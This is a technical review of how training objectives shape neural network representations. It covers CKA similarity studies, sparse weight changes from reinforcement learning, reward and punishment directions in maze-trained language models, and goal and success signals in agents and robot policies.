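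The difference between the objectives seems to come more from the training target than from how the input is corrupted. Masked siamese networks hide patches, as MAE does, but are trained to match views, and their representations resembled those of MoCo-v3 and DINO much more than those of MAE. However, the training setups also differed. MAE trained for 800 epochs with only random cropping, while MoCo-v3 and DINO trained for 300 epochs and also used flips, blur and colour changes. For view matching, these augmentations are part of the objective as well as a confound in the comparison.

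Linear probes showed where each network held the information needed to recognise ImageNet's categories. The probes read the CLS token, either from the last layer alone or from several layers at once. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Network | Last layer | Last and best other layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 77.8 | 78.0 | 77.2 |
| MoCo-v3 | 76.3 | 76.6 | 75.8 |
| MAE | 67.7 | 69.5 | 70.1 |

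A probe on all layers improved MAE's accuracy by 2.4 points but didn't improve DINO's or MoCo-v3's. Giving the probe a second copy of MAE's last layer didn't produce this gain, so the probe's larger size alone doesn't explain it. A three-layer nonlinear probe on the last layer improved MAE's accuracy by 1.3 points, so that layer also contains some category information that a linear probe can't use. Both gains are small compared with the 10-point gap between MAE and DINO. Much of the information DINO provides for classification is therefore either missing from MAE's CLS token or in a form these probes can't use.

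MAE's representation is better for some other purposes. With frozen encoders, MAE reached an average precision of 30.3 in object detection, against 28.8 for MoCo-v3. DINO scored 32.6 when trained as usual on crops of several sizes, and 30.0 without those crops. MAE's final layer is a poor source of category information because reconstruction never required the network to gather that information there. This differs from the problem that *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026) describes in final layers generally, which is that they are often too specialised for the pretraining objective.

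After MAE was fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels, adding earlier layers to the probe no longer helped, and the network's representations became highly similar to those of a MoCo-v3 that had not been fine-tuned. The attention and normalisation layers, which had differed most, became the most similar. So fine-tuning can remove differences that begin in early layers.

### Changing the loss or changing the task

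The loss can change without changing the information a network needs. All nine classification losses compare the output with the same label, so early layers that detect edges, textures and parts of objects are useful for each of them. The losses differ in how tightly the network should pack each category, and the last blocks can adjust that. A network that must reconstruct pixels needs different information from the start, including where things are and what they look like in detail.

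The two studies also used different architectures, convolutional networks in one and mainly transformers in the other. But the MoCo-v3 and DINO networks are transformers too, and Shekhar and colleagues compared them by the same method they used for MAE. Both are trained to match views of an image, but MoCo-v3's loss is contrastive, like SimCLR's, and DINO's is not. The two networks diverged only in the last quarter of their layers. Transformers trained on the same task with different losses can therefore differ only in their late layers, even without labels.

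A harder test is to change the task while keeping a convolutional network. Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021), in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR and with labels, using three random starts for each. The outputs of corresponding blocks stayed similar until the last group of blocks and then diverged rapidly. The simple rule predicts earlier differences, because matching views and naming categories look like different tasks. *Assessing the State of Self-Supervised Human Activity Recognition using Wearables* (2022) also found that early layers trained with and without labels were similar and later ones diverged, in networks that recognise activities from motion sensors.

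The rule needs to depend on how much of the same information two tasks require. View matching and classification overlap a good deal, because both reward a network for ignoring a photograph's crop and lighting while keeping what identifies the object. Grigg and colleagues found direct signs of this overlap in SimCLR. As its representations became less sensitive to the image alterations used in training, they also came to reflect the categories more closely, and a linear probe's accuracy on the categories rose all the way through the encoder. Training with labels, however, did not make the network insensitive to those alterations. MAE also came to resemble a view-matching network after it was fine-tuned to classify, which is consistent with the overlap.

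This explanation is circular if two tasks are called "similar" only because their networks diverge late. Similarity can be checked independently by training a probe for one task on an encoder trained for the other. By that measure, classification is much closer to view matching than to reconstruction, since classification probes score about 10 points higher on DINO's encoder than on MAE's. But this is one comparison with a few methods, and nobody in these studies measured task similarity first and then used it to predict the depth at which networks would diverge.

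The studies also took measurements at different places within a block. Each block of a ResNet adds its output to a running total, as transformer layers do. Grigg and colleagues found that the totals stayed similar between the two networks but the additions differed substantially after the very early layers, so the networks reached similar representations by different steps. Shekhar and colleagues found the largest differences in the attention layers, which also compute additions, so their results may differ from the nine-loss study's partly because they looked inside the blocks. That can't explain the whole difference, because MAE fell behind MoCo-v3 at separating categories after the third block, even when measured on the output of whole blocks.

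Surveys of trained models suggest that the objective matters, but they do not show at which depth. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets, generally using the last representation before the output. The models grouped by training objective, with no obvious grouping by architecture or size. However, their objectives were partly tied to their training data. For example, only models trained on images with captions had used the largest datasets, and every model trained on the 21,000-category version of ImageNet had learned from labels.

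*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports a preregistered comparison of networks trained with two contrastive losses, InfoNCE (used by SimCLR) and a spectral loss. The agreement score was 0.313 between networks trained with different losses, compared with 0.715 and 0.640 between networks trained with the same loss. Although the two losses share a task, the learned representations differed far more than a change of random initialization would explain. The scores don't show where in the network the difference lies.

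Training transformers with the nine classification losses would test the rule more directly. So would training a ResNet-50 to reconstruct pixels and comparing it block by block with one trained to classify.

### What CKA can miss

Most of this evidence depends on CKA, which can be high even when two networks encode different information. In the cat-and-dog example, network A outputs only the species, while network D also outputs the colour at 0.3 of the usual strength. Their CKA is 0.996 because large features dominate the score, yet a probe could read colour perfectly from D and not at all from A. The high similarity of early layers in the nine-loss study therefore shows that their main patterns agree, but each loss could still have added small features there. This is an important gap when looking for traces of a learned goal, which may be only a small part of the activations.

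A low CKA score can also mislead. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), unequal scaling and duplicated or redundant features can all lower CKA between networks that are otherwise exactly aligned. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives the same effect for irrelevant noise. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a case in which moving a single data point far away in one of two identical representations reduced their CKA almost to zero, although the categories remained just as easy to separate. Researchers also adjusted several layers to produce CKA scores chosen in advance while hardly changing what the network did. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023) found that they could often manipulate CKA without substantially changing a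 model's behaviour.

Part of the late divergence in the nine-loss study could be of this kind, since the losses changed the spread and sparsity of the activations. But the transfer results don't depend on CKA. The drop from 60.3 to 15.3 per cent on Cars means that the features held less information a linear classifier could use.

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt) points out that common similarity measures disagree even on whether networks that differ only in their random start learn similar representations. One alternative is stitching, which trains a small map from a layer of one network into the next layer of another and tests whether the combined network still works. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) found that such a map can preserve high accuracy even when CKA drops considerably. Stitching tests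 whether one network can use another's representation after translation, while CKA measures whether the representations already have the same shape. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) adds that CKA's values have no intuitive meaning, whereas stitching gives an accuracy.

Recent criticism concerns sample size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the ordinary estimate of CKA is above zero even for unrelated representations, by an amount that grows roughly with the number of dimensions divided by the number of images. Reporting the best match among many pairs of layers inflates the result further, and more so for deeper networks. Their remedy is to shuffle the images in one network many times, recompute the score each time, and find the level τ that only 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed.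 The calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the raw score s is below τ. With s = 0.5 and τ = 0.4, it is only 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to earlier evidence that vision models and language models become more alike as they improve. The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ranking fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure based only on which items are each other's nearest neighbours. They conclude that networks with different objectives and data increasingly match in which inputs they place close together, but not in the distances between them.

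This bias could distort where an objective's effect seems to occur. An early block of a ResNet-50 outputs about eight times as many numbers per image as the last one, so an uncorrected score could make the early layers look too similar. The two main studies are less vulnerable to this than many others because they compared corresponding layers of equal size and used a version of CKA that works on small batches. Shekhar and colleagues describe its components as unbiased and found that scores hardly changed when they varied the batch size and the number of images.

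Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that CKA has no unbiased estimator, so the correction can't be perfect. They study a related distance that subtracts the two similarity tables instead of taking their cosine. Its square has an unbiased estimator, and the number of images needed doesn't rise with the complexity of the inputs. None of this work has yet used a calibrated measure to repeat the nine-loss comparison or the comparison of MAE with view matching.

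### A change of objective in language models

Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) report a parallel result without using CKA in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*. They compared Qwen2.5, trained to predict the next token, with LLaDA, a diffusion model trained to restore whole sequences from corrupted versions. For each model, they measured the cosine similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers. In LLaDA, layers 1 to 13 hardly changed the representation, with similarities above 0.95, and most of the refinement happened in later layers. Qwen2.5 had no such plateau in similarity.

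They then skipped layers to test whether the similarity mattered. LLaDA kept 94 per cent of its score on school mathematics problems without six of its layers, while Qwen2.5 kept only 42 per cent without four. As the rule predicts, the models, whose objectives set different tasks, differ in their early layers, and the skipping test supports this. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because the models come from different families and LLaDA was the only diffusion model of comparable size trained from scratch that the researchers could find.

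A third model, Dream-7B, started from Qwen2.5's weights and then received diffusion training, but its layers still followed Qwen2.5's pattern closely. MAE's attention layers, by contrast, changed greatly when fine-tuned on a new task. An objective introduced late in training may therefore reorganise the whole network or leave most of the earlier structure in place, and the objective alone isn't enough to predict which.

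## Which parts of a language model do pretraining and reinforcement learning change?

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token. Because the output layer is linear, the layers below it must do all the nonlinear computation. The last of those layers may therefore play the same role as the projector in SimCLR, and tests on trained models partly support this. Reinforcement learning fits this explanation less well. It changes weights at nearly every depth but barely changes the output layer, even though the reward depends only on the model's output.

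### The last layer is rarely the best

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, used each layer's output as a summary of a text and tested the summaries on 32 classification, clustering and ranking tasks. Their models included Pythia and Llama 3, transformers that predict the next token, and Mamba, which has the same objective but uses a running state instead of attention. They also tested BERT, a transformer that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. An intermediate layer beat the last one on nearly every task. The average gain ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often about halfway up the network. Batra and colleagues later found that combining several layers usually works better than using the last layer alone, and that choosing the layers well helps more in deeper networks.

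Skean and colleagues explain the pattern as a balance in the middle layers, which have discarded much of the low-level detail about individual tokens but still hold most of the content. The early layers still carry a lot of that detail, and the last layer can become too specialised in the pretraining task. After the words "The capital of France is", for example, the final hidden state has to make "Paris" the most probable next token, which is of little use to someone sorting texts by subject.

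To measure how much a layer compresses a text, the researchers put the hidden states of a prompt's tokens in a table Z, with one row per token. The matrix K = ZZᵀ has eigenvalues λᵢ, and dividing each by their sum gives shares pᵢ. The prompt entropy is

S = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy S is high if the hidden states spread evenly over many directions and low if a few directions dominate. Four directions with equal shares give S = 1.39, and since e^1.39 ≈ 4, the layer effectively uses four directions. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give S = 0.17, and e^0.17 ≈ 1.2, so the layer effectively uses about 1.2 directions.

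In Pythia, prompt entropy dips sharply in the middle layers, and the dip is deeper in larger models and deepens during training. Across Pythia's saved checkpoints, the middle layers changed the most by these measures, while the earliest layers changed very little after the initial phase. Much of the change during pretraining therefore happens well below the last layers, even if those are the most specialised.

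It is less certain that compression is what makes the middle layers useful. Entropy and several related measures were strongly associated with task scores across the layers of a small Pythia model. But the main statistic, distance correlation, measures the strength of an association and not its direction, so it can't show that more compression means better scores.

### The objective or the type of data?

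Skean and colleagues conclude that this pattern comes from autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each item from the ones before it, rather than from language itself. They fitted probes for ImageNet's categories to each layer of five vision transformers. Accuracy rose through to the last layers in four of them: ViT, which learned from labels, DINOv2, which learned from altered views, and BEiT and MAE, which learned to reconstruct hidden patches. The fifth, AIM, predicts an image's patches one after another, much as a language model predicts tokens, and its entropy dipped and its accuracy peaked in the middle layers. BERT, which is trained on text but not autoregressively, kept a high and fairly even entropy across its layers.

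This is better evidence about the entropy dip than about the weakness of the last layer, because BERT's intermediate layers also beat its last one even though BERT isn't autoregressive. Mamba shares Pythia's objective but had a flatter entropy curve, so the architecture matters too. Comparing BERT with autoregressive transformers also confounds the objective with attention, since each position in an autoregressive transformer can normally use only the text up to that point, whereas each position in BERT can use the whole text. Skean and colleagues attribute BERT's high entropy to this wider access, which depends on attention as much as on the loss. For the vision models, a rise in ImageNet accuracy up to the last layer doesn't guarantee a rise on other tasks. Bolya and colleagues found that DINOv2's late layers got worse at questions about images.

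Further training can change the profile again. Researchers have converted Llama 3 into a model for summarising texts by letting it attend in both directions and training it without labels. This raised its prompt entropy, while a version with an added supervised stage had lower entropy than the original Llama 3. Qwen2.5-Math, which received extra mathematical pretraining and examples of step-by-step reasoning, kept higher entropy than Qwen2.5.

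### Imitation and reward

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. If p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt x, the two methods push the weights in these directions:

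- supervised fine-tuning: ∇ log p(y | x), where y is an example answer
- reinforcement learning: r(x, y) ∇ log p(y | x), where the model wrote y and r is the reward

Both gradients enter the network through the same output layer. They differ in where the answer came from and how much weight it gets. If r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the second formula is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. Practical methods usually subtract an average reward from r, so that training makes below-average answers less likely.

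In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. They counted a weight as unchanged if its two values differed by no more than 0.00001. Across ten models and seven algorithms, reinforcement learning left between 68.5 and 96.0 per cent of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. The result didn't depend on short training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for over 8,000 steps directly from a pretrained model, and 86.0 per cent of its weights were unchanged.

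It would be natural to credit the reward for this difference, but the study's own controls point to the answers that the model trains on. One of the seven algorithms, direct preference optimisation (DPO), learns from pairs of better and worse answers, which need not come from the model itself. Mukherjee and colleagues compared DPO and supervised fine-tuning on answers that were close to what the model would already write and on answers that weren't. The shares of weights left unchanged, in per cent, were:

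| Training | Answers close to the model's own | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 91.2 | 6.8 |
| DPO | 81.4 | about 7 |

The base models differ from cell to cell, but the columns differ far more than the rows. When a model already gives an answer a high probability, learning from it takes only a small adjustment. The penalty that many algorithms impose for moving away from the starting model made almost no difference, with 69.8 per cent of weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8 per cent without it. A small number of changed weights therefore suggests that a model was trained on text like its own, but is poor evidence of which objective it was trained on.

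### Few weights, at every depth

Mukherjee and colleagues examined two models layer by layer and found a similar share of changed weights in nearly every layer and every type of matrix, rather than a few completely rewritten layers. Only the normalisation layers stayed almost entirely unchanged.

The changes were also nearly full rank. The rank of an update is the number of independent directions in which it can alter a layer's output, and in four models it averaged more than 99 per cent of the maximum. An update can have full rank even if it changes few weights. For example, changing only the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix alters one weight in 4,096, or 0.02 per cent, but can change every one of the layer's outputs. Conversely, adding the product of a column vector and a row vector can change all 16.8 million weights but moves the output along only one direction. The number of changed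 weights therefore gives little indication of how much a layer's function has changed. Even a change confined to an early layer would affect the later layers that receive its output.

*Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output layer in models with seven billion weights. Reinforcement learning seldom changed either. In the layers between them, the amount of change was roughly the same at every depth. Supervised fine-tuning also made most of its changes in those middle layers, but it changed the output layer considerably as well.

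Under reinforcement learning, the layer closest to the loss was among those that changed least. A layer can play a part in training without changing much itself. In the toy network y = w·u·x, the gradient still reaches u when w is held fixed, and an unchanged output layer can produce quite different text when the hidden states it receives change. An overseer who compared only the output layers of the two models would therefore miss most of what training had changed.

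Two runs from the same base model tend to change many of the same weights, but in different directions. When Mukherjee and colleagues varied only the random seed, about 60 per cent of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37 per cent expected by chance. Wu and colleagues compared pairs of public models that different groups had trained with reinforcement learning, and found that the changes in each layer were almost orthogonal (cosine similarity near zero). These findings are compatible because updates to the same weights can be orthogonal. For example, the updates (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) change the same two weights and have a cosine similarity of zero.

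Because of this mismatch, averaging the weights of two models trained by reinforcement learning lowered their accuracy on school mathematics problems, while averaging those of two supervised models raised it. The mismatch also means that subtracting the weights before training from the weights after it gives a direction that is largely specific to one run, which may not help researchers find the same learned goal in another model.

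The optimiser may also spread its changes more widely than the behaviour requires. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii et al., 2025) shows that trained steering vectors can match the performance of full fine-tuning without changing the original weights. A few added vectors can therefore be enough to produce much of the improvement, but ordinary training may still change different layers from the ones where those vectors are added.

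### How much of the sparsity is rounding?

Language models usually run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, calculated that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size disappears in rounding. At 0.000003, a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, the standard optimiser moves a weight by about that much per step. A weight of 0.02 must move by about 0.00008 before its BF16 value changes, which takes about 26 steps in the same direction.

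In their own training runs, about 99 per cent of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99 per cent kept the same BF16 value after rounding. Training software normally keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where small changes accumulate, so some of them show up in the BF16 values later. Learning rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable, so reinforcement learning tends to use lower rates, at which rounding hides most of each step's changes.

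Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the same explanation in *The Path Not Taken* by raising the learning rate, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that most of the sparsity disappeared when the weights were stored with 32 bits.

The fixed tolerance of 0.00001 causes a second distortion, because a weight of 0.0001 could change by 9 per cent and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues instead scaled the tolerance to the size of each weight, which amounts to checking whether the stored bits are identical. They found that 53.8 per cent of the weights in the public model DeepScaleR-1.5B were unchanged, compared with the 77.4 per cent that Wu and colleagues found with the fixed tolerance. Across all the models that Zhu and colleagues checked, reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 per cent of the weights unchanged, while supervised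 fine-tuning left 0.6 to 19 per cent unchanged.

The contrast between the two kinds of training still holds, but Mukherjee and colleagues' stronger claim, inferred from one model, that training never touched about 70 per cent of its weights does not. They also retrained two models while freezing every weight outside the changed set. The results were nearly the same as from ordinary training, with 94.0 and 90.5 per cent of the weights identical. We would expect much of this similarity from rounding, because freezing a weight makes little difference if its updates never change its stored value.

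Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation. They compared five models that had started from one base model and gone through reinforcement learning with different data and algorithms. When they compared one layer's query matrix across pairs of runs, on average 58 per cent of the weights that changed in either run changed in both, against 43 per cent expected by chance. They argue that the pretrained model's structure steers the updates away from the directions in which its matrices stretch their inputs most. Part of the overlap could still come from rounding, since the same weights were small at the start of all five runs, and a small change to a small weight is less likely to be rounded away.

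Gradients in reinforcement learning reach nearly all of the network's weights, not just those in one part. Rounding hides some of the resulting updates, so the real change is spread even more widely than the stored values suggest.

### Reward and punishment in a neutral maze

Weight comparisons don't show what the changed layers represent. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) studied this through activations. They used reinforcement learning to train several language models to navigate a maze made of emoji, chosen to be neither pleasant nor unpleasant in themselves. The researchers call the rewarded tile "gold" and the punished one "mold", but the models saw only the emoji. In *functional-wellbeing*, a replication of the study, Africa lists the rewards as 20 for gold, −10 for mold and −0.1 for each step on an ordinary path tile.

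Han and colleagues then computed a reward vector by averaging the activations for moves that led to gold and subtracting the average for the other moves. They computed a punishment vector the same way from moves that led to mold, and tested both vectors on material unrelated to the maze. The punishment vector made tokens about failure and impossibility more likely and pointed in a similar direction to vectors for negative emotions. Adding it to the activations made the models describe themselves more negatively, refuse more requests, express more uncertainty and go back over their reasoning excessively. The reward vector had the opposite effects and pointed in nearly the opposite direction.

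These effects persisted when the researchers swapped the emoji that brought reward and punishment. They also persisted across model sizes and families, across reinforcement learning algorithms, and whether training updated all the weights or only a small added set. Han and colleagues interpret the line between the two vectors as an axis of "functional welfare", meaning an internal measure of the model's success or failure in reaching its goals. They do not claim that the models experience anything.

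In the most important control, vectors from the maze-trained models had the same steering effects on models that had never been trained on the maze. The effects also appeared in models that had only been pretrained. In a model without maze training, the axis didn't distinguish gold from mold, but it did distinguish correct from incorrect answers to other questions. Han and colleagues conclude that the training recruited an existing axis rather than creating one. On this account, the maze training taught the model to connect two meaningless symbols to a representation it already had.

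Steering alone would be weak evidence for that conclusion, since steering along a direction can change a model's output even if the model barely uses that direction. The link with correct answers adds support because it appears without any intervention, but it doesn't establish that the untrained model uses the axis when generating text.

### Which layers, and how opposite?

Africa's replication computes the vectors at every layer but judges the result by the average over the late ones. In the early layers, the reward and punishment vectors have a strongly negative cosine in every model, simply because gold and mold are different emoji. The late-layer averages were:

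| Model | Training steps | Cosine between reward and punishment vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 400 | −0.54 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 375 | −0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 400 | 0.09 |

The opposition in Qwen3-14B developed during training. The Llama model never mastered the maze, so its low figure may only mean that it hadn't learned what the tiles were worth. Given these numbers, the late layers are a sensible place to look for the effect. The early layers may also have changed, but the difference between the symbols would mask any change there.

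One question raised in discussion of the study was how much of the opposition comes from the way the vectors are calculated. If the researchers had subtracted mold from gold for one vector and gold from mold for the other, the two would be exact opposites by definition. They avoided this by including the path moves in each comparison. With G, M and P for the average activations on gold, mold and path moves, the vectors are

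- reward: G − (M + P)/2
- punishment: M − (G + P)/2

However, the neutral value for this cosine is −0.5, not zero. That is the result when the three averages are equally far from one another, as they would be if the model merely treated the three kinds of move as different. Qwen3-4B's cosine of −0.54 is barely below that. A cosine of −0.86 requires the average for path moves to lie roughly between the other two, as it should on a scale from bad to good. Han and colleagues also subtracted only the path-move average from each of the other two, and the resulting vectors still pointed in opposite directions. This is stronger evidence, because three equally distant averages would then give a cosine of +0.5.

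*desiderata for functional welfare experiments on llms* raises another objection, that the axis combines two things: keeping track of whether a task is going well, and reacting to failure with gloom, refusals or lost confidence. Moving a failing model towards the "good" end might therefore reduce these reactions by making the model worse at noticing its failure. A low probe reading is ambiguous for the same reason, since it could come from a model that has calmly registered a mistake or from one whose behaviour is about to deteriorate.

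The axis also doesn't show whether a trained model has a general preference for gold, because a model can represent that a move in the maze went well without tending to seek out the same emoji elsewhere.

### Comparing a model before and after training

A difference between two checkpoints reflects the data, the learning rate and the length of training as well as the objective. To isolate the effect of the objective, researchers need a second model that started from the same checkpoint and differed only in what it was trained to achieve. The closest comparisons in these studies used supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on answers close to the model's own left most weights unchanged, just as reinforcement learning did. When Han and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning in the maze, most of the effects remained. In both cases, researchers who compared only the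 checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning would have attributed to it something that another kind of training can also produce.

The maze study also shows a weakness in searching for features that exist only after training. Suppose that, before training, the value along an axis is 1 for correct answers, −1 for wrong ones, and 0 for both gold and mold. After training, the values for answers are the same, but gold is now 1 and mold is −1. The later model has no new feature. Comparing the two models along this axis would show no difference on ordinary questions but a large one on the maze. The comparison has to include inputs like those the model was rewarded on, and an overseer who doesn't know what was rewarded may not have them.

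The earlier checkpoint is still useful for testing a probe. If a vector steers the model just as well before maze training, its effect on mood or confidence comes from pretraining, regardless of the data researchers used to find it. Maze training added the response to gold and mold, so a probe has to detect that response to show anything about what the model learned in the mazes.

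## In agents built from modules, where are goals and values stored?

Some agents are easier to study than a language model because their designers gave each part a job, such as encoding the goal, remembering past observations or predicting reward. Researchers can check what information each part actually contains. A language model has no part designed to encode a goal, so researchers had to infer from its activations what the maze training had taught it.

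### A goal that arrives as an input

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents on about 700,000 games in simulated three-dimensional worlds. In each game, the agent had a goal made of simple conditions, such as "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent". The alternatives on either side of the "or" are the goal's options. The agent earned a reward at every step where its goal was satisfied.

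Its network works as follows:

1. A recurrent core updates a running memory from the camera image and from the forces on any object the agent holds. It doesn't receive the goal.
2. A small predictor estimates from this memory which of the goal's conditions currently hold.
3. A goal module turns the goal into a list of numbers.
4. An attention module uses that list and the predicted conditions to select the relevant parts of the memory. It does this once for the whole goal and once for each option.
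5. A value head estimates the future reward for each selection, and the network computes its action from the selection with the highest value.

If the estimates are 4 for the whole goal, 3 for the first option and 6 for the second, the agent acts on the second. Value predictions therefore help choose actions in this design, whereas a critic normally only guides training.

Stooke and colleagues recorded the outputs of the core, the goal module and the attention module during 30,000 test episodes. For each module, they fitted without labels a two-dimensional map that places similar activations close together. They counted a property as present if position on the map identified it with a balanced accuracy of at least 80 per cent, where guessing gives 50.

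The core and the attention module represented how far the episode had progressed and whether the agent was holding something, while the goal module represented neither. Details of the game, such as the number of options, were clear in the goal module but did not appear in the attention module's output. Stooke and colleagues infer that any decision depending on those details can be made within the goal module. A probe placed only near the action output could have missed these details. However, such a map captures only the most prominent patterns, so weaker traces of the details may have reached the attention module.

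The activations also showed whether the agent was in a rewarding state, although the policy never received the reward as an input. They didn't show the status of every condition in the goal. The agent seems to have tracked mainly the conditions of the option it was pursuing.

In another test, the researchers changed the goal partway through an episode, which had never happened in training. The agent scored almost exactly as well as one whose memory they had reset at that moment. Its behaviour followed whatever goal the input currently specified. So the goal module held the instructions for one game, while the tendency to follow such instructions was learned in training and stored in the weights. The analysis doesn't locate that tendency in any one module.

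### Reading success from a robot policy

Many robot policies built on vision-language models learn by imitating demonstrations and have no goal module or value head. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such policies still contain information about how likely an attempt is to succeed.

They used 311,719 frames from 1,400 simulated attempts at tabletop tasks, some successful and some not. Every frame of a failed attempt had a target of 0. For a successful attempt of T steps, the target at step t was

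v = 0.99^(T − 1 − t)

so the last frame had a target of 1 and a frame 100 steps earlier had a target of 0.37. The researchers froze each network and fitted linear probes to predict this target. They tested the probes on new attempts at familiar tasks and, separately, on tasks left out of the probes' training. The scores below are R², the share of the target's variation that a probe explains. Predicting the average every time gives 0, and a worse prediction gives a negative score.

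| Source of the features | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pi0.5 (robot policy) | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| OpenVLA (robot policy) | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 (images only) | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP (images and captions) | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Robot's own position readings | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Pi0 (robot policy) | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Elapsed share of the attempt | 0.03 | 0.03 |

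The random projection scored 0.39 on new tasks without any learned features, so part of the target is easy to recover from the data. DINOv2 and CLIP, which were never trained to control a robot, came within 0.04 of the best policies. Most of the signal therefore seems to reflect what a nearly finished task looks like, with little attributable to the imitation objective.

The probes picked up more than the time step and the task. When Zhang and colleagues compared frames from the same task and time step, a Pi0.5 probe gave the higher score to the frame with the higher target in 94 per cent of pairs. With shuffled labels, the figure was 50 per cent.

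But it's unclear whether the signal is a value for the robot's assigned goal. Pi0.5's best features for new tasks came from its vision encoder, which doesn't receive the instruction. Features from later layers changed when the researchers swapped the instruction, but the probe scored the original instruction higher in only 54 per cent of pairs in one run, and in fewer than half in two others.

Zhang and colleagues also used a probe to choose among 16 short sequences of movements proposed by Pi0.5. Compared with random choice, success at pushing a plate rose from 33.7 to 44.3 per cent, and success at placing a bottle in a wine rack rose from 36.0 to 44.0 per cent. Success at opening a drawer hardly improved. The researchers first tried every sequence in a simulator, gave priority to any that completed the task, and otherwise added the simulator's reward to the probe's score. The gains therefore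 can't be credited to the probe alone, and they don't show that Pi0.5 uses this information when it acts on its own.

### Is the signal squeezed out near the action?

Pi0 scored 0.07, far below the other policies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that information about success remains where a network represents the scene in relation to the goal, and is "squeezed out" where training has compressed the representation towards actions. That would resemble what happens in a projection head, but their own results give several reasons to doubt this explanation.

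The table reports the best features from each network. For new tasks, Pi0's best features came from its vision encoder, the part farthest from the action output, so squeezing near the output can't explain a weak signal in the encoder. On familiar tasks, its best features came from the final layer of the vision-language model, the opposite of what the suggestion predicts. A score so far below that of a random projection could also come from a problem in how the features were extracted.

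Pi0.5 also generates movements with a separate action expert, yet probes on its vision-language model's final output ordered about 90 per cent or more of the matched pairs correctly. The action expert reads from every layer of that model, so information can affect the action without passing through the last layer.

A probe may also score low on new tasks because it failed to transfer, rather than because the information was missing. On another benchmark, RobotWin, probes of Pi0.5 scored between 0.83 and 0.87 on familiar tasks but between −0.78 and −0.93 on new ones.

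Other researchers have found related signals in Pi0 itself. *SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector that reads a policy's last hidden layer, just before the network turns it into movements. On unseen tasks in one simulator, the detector reached an AUROC of about 0.73 for Pi0 (chance is 0.5). Measuring how much ten sampled actions disagreed did slightly better, at 0.75, so the detector may partly have been detecting the policy's uncertainty about its next movement. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also describes failure detectors trained on late or fairly late layers, including layer 18 of Pi0.5's vision-language model.

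Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, used linear probes to predict what share of a successful demonstration remained. The probes worked about equally well on Pi0 and Pi0.5. They also worked, though less accurately, on PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which both policies are built, before any robot training. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' target, this one includes no failures and partly measures elapsed time, but the result makes it unlikely that Pi0 generally lacks such information.

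Some evidence supports a milder version of the squeezing idea. Bhardwaj and colleagues could read progress most easily from the vision encoder and the first few layers of Pi0.5's language model, and less easily from deeper layers. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026) compares a vision-language model with a robot policy further trained from it, and reports that the training made visual depth, the distance to things in the scene, harder to read in the late layers. The late layers can therefore lose some readable information when a network learns to act, though this result is for visual depth and not for success.

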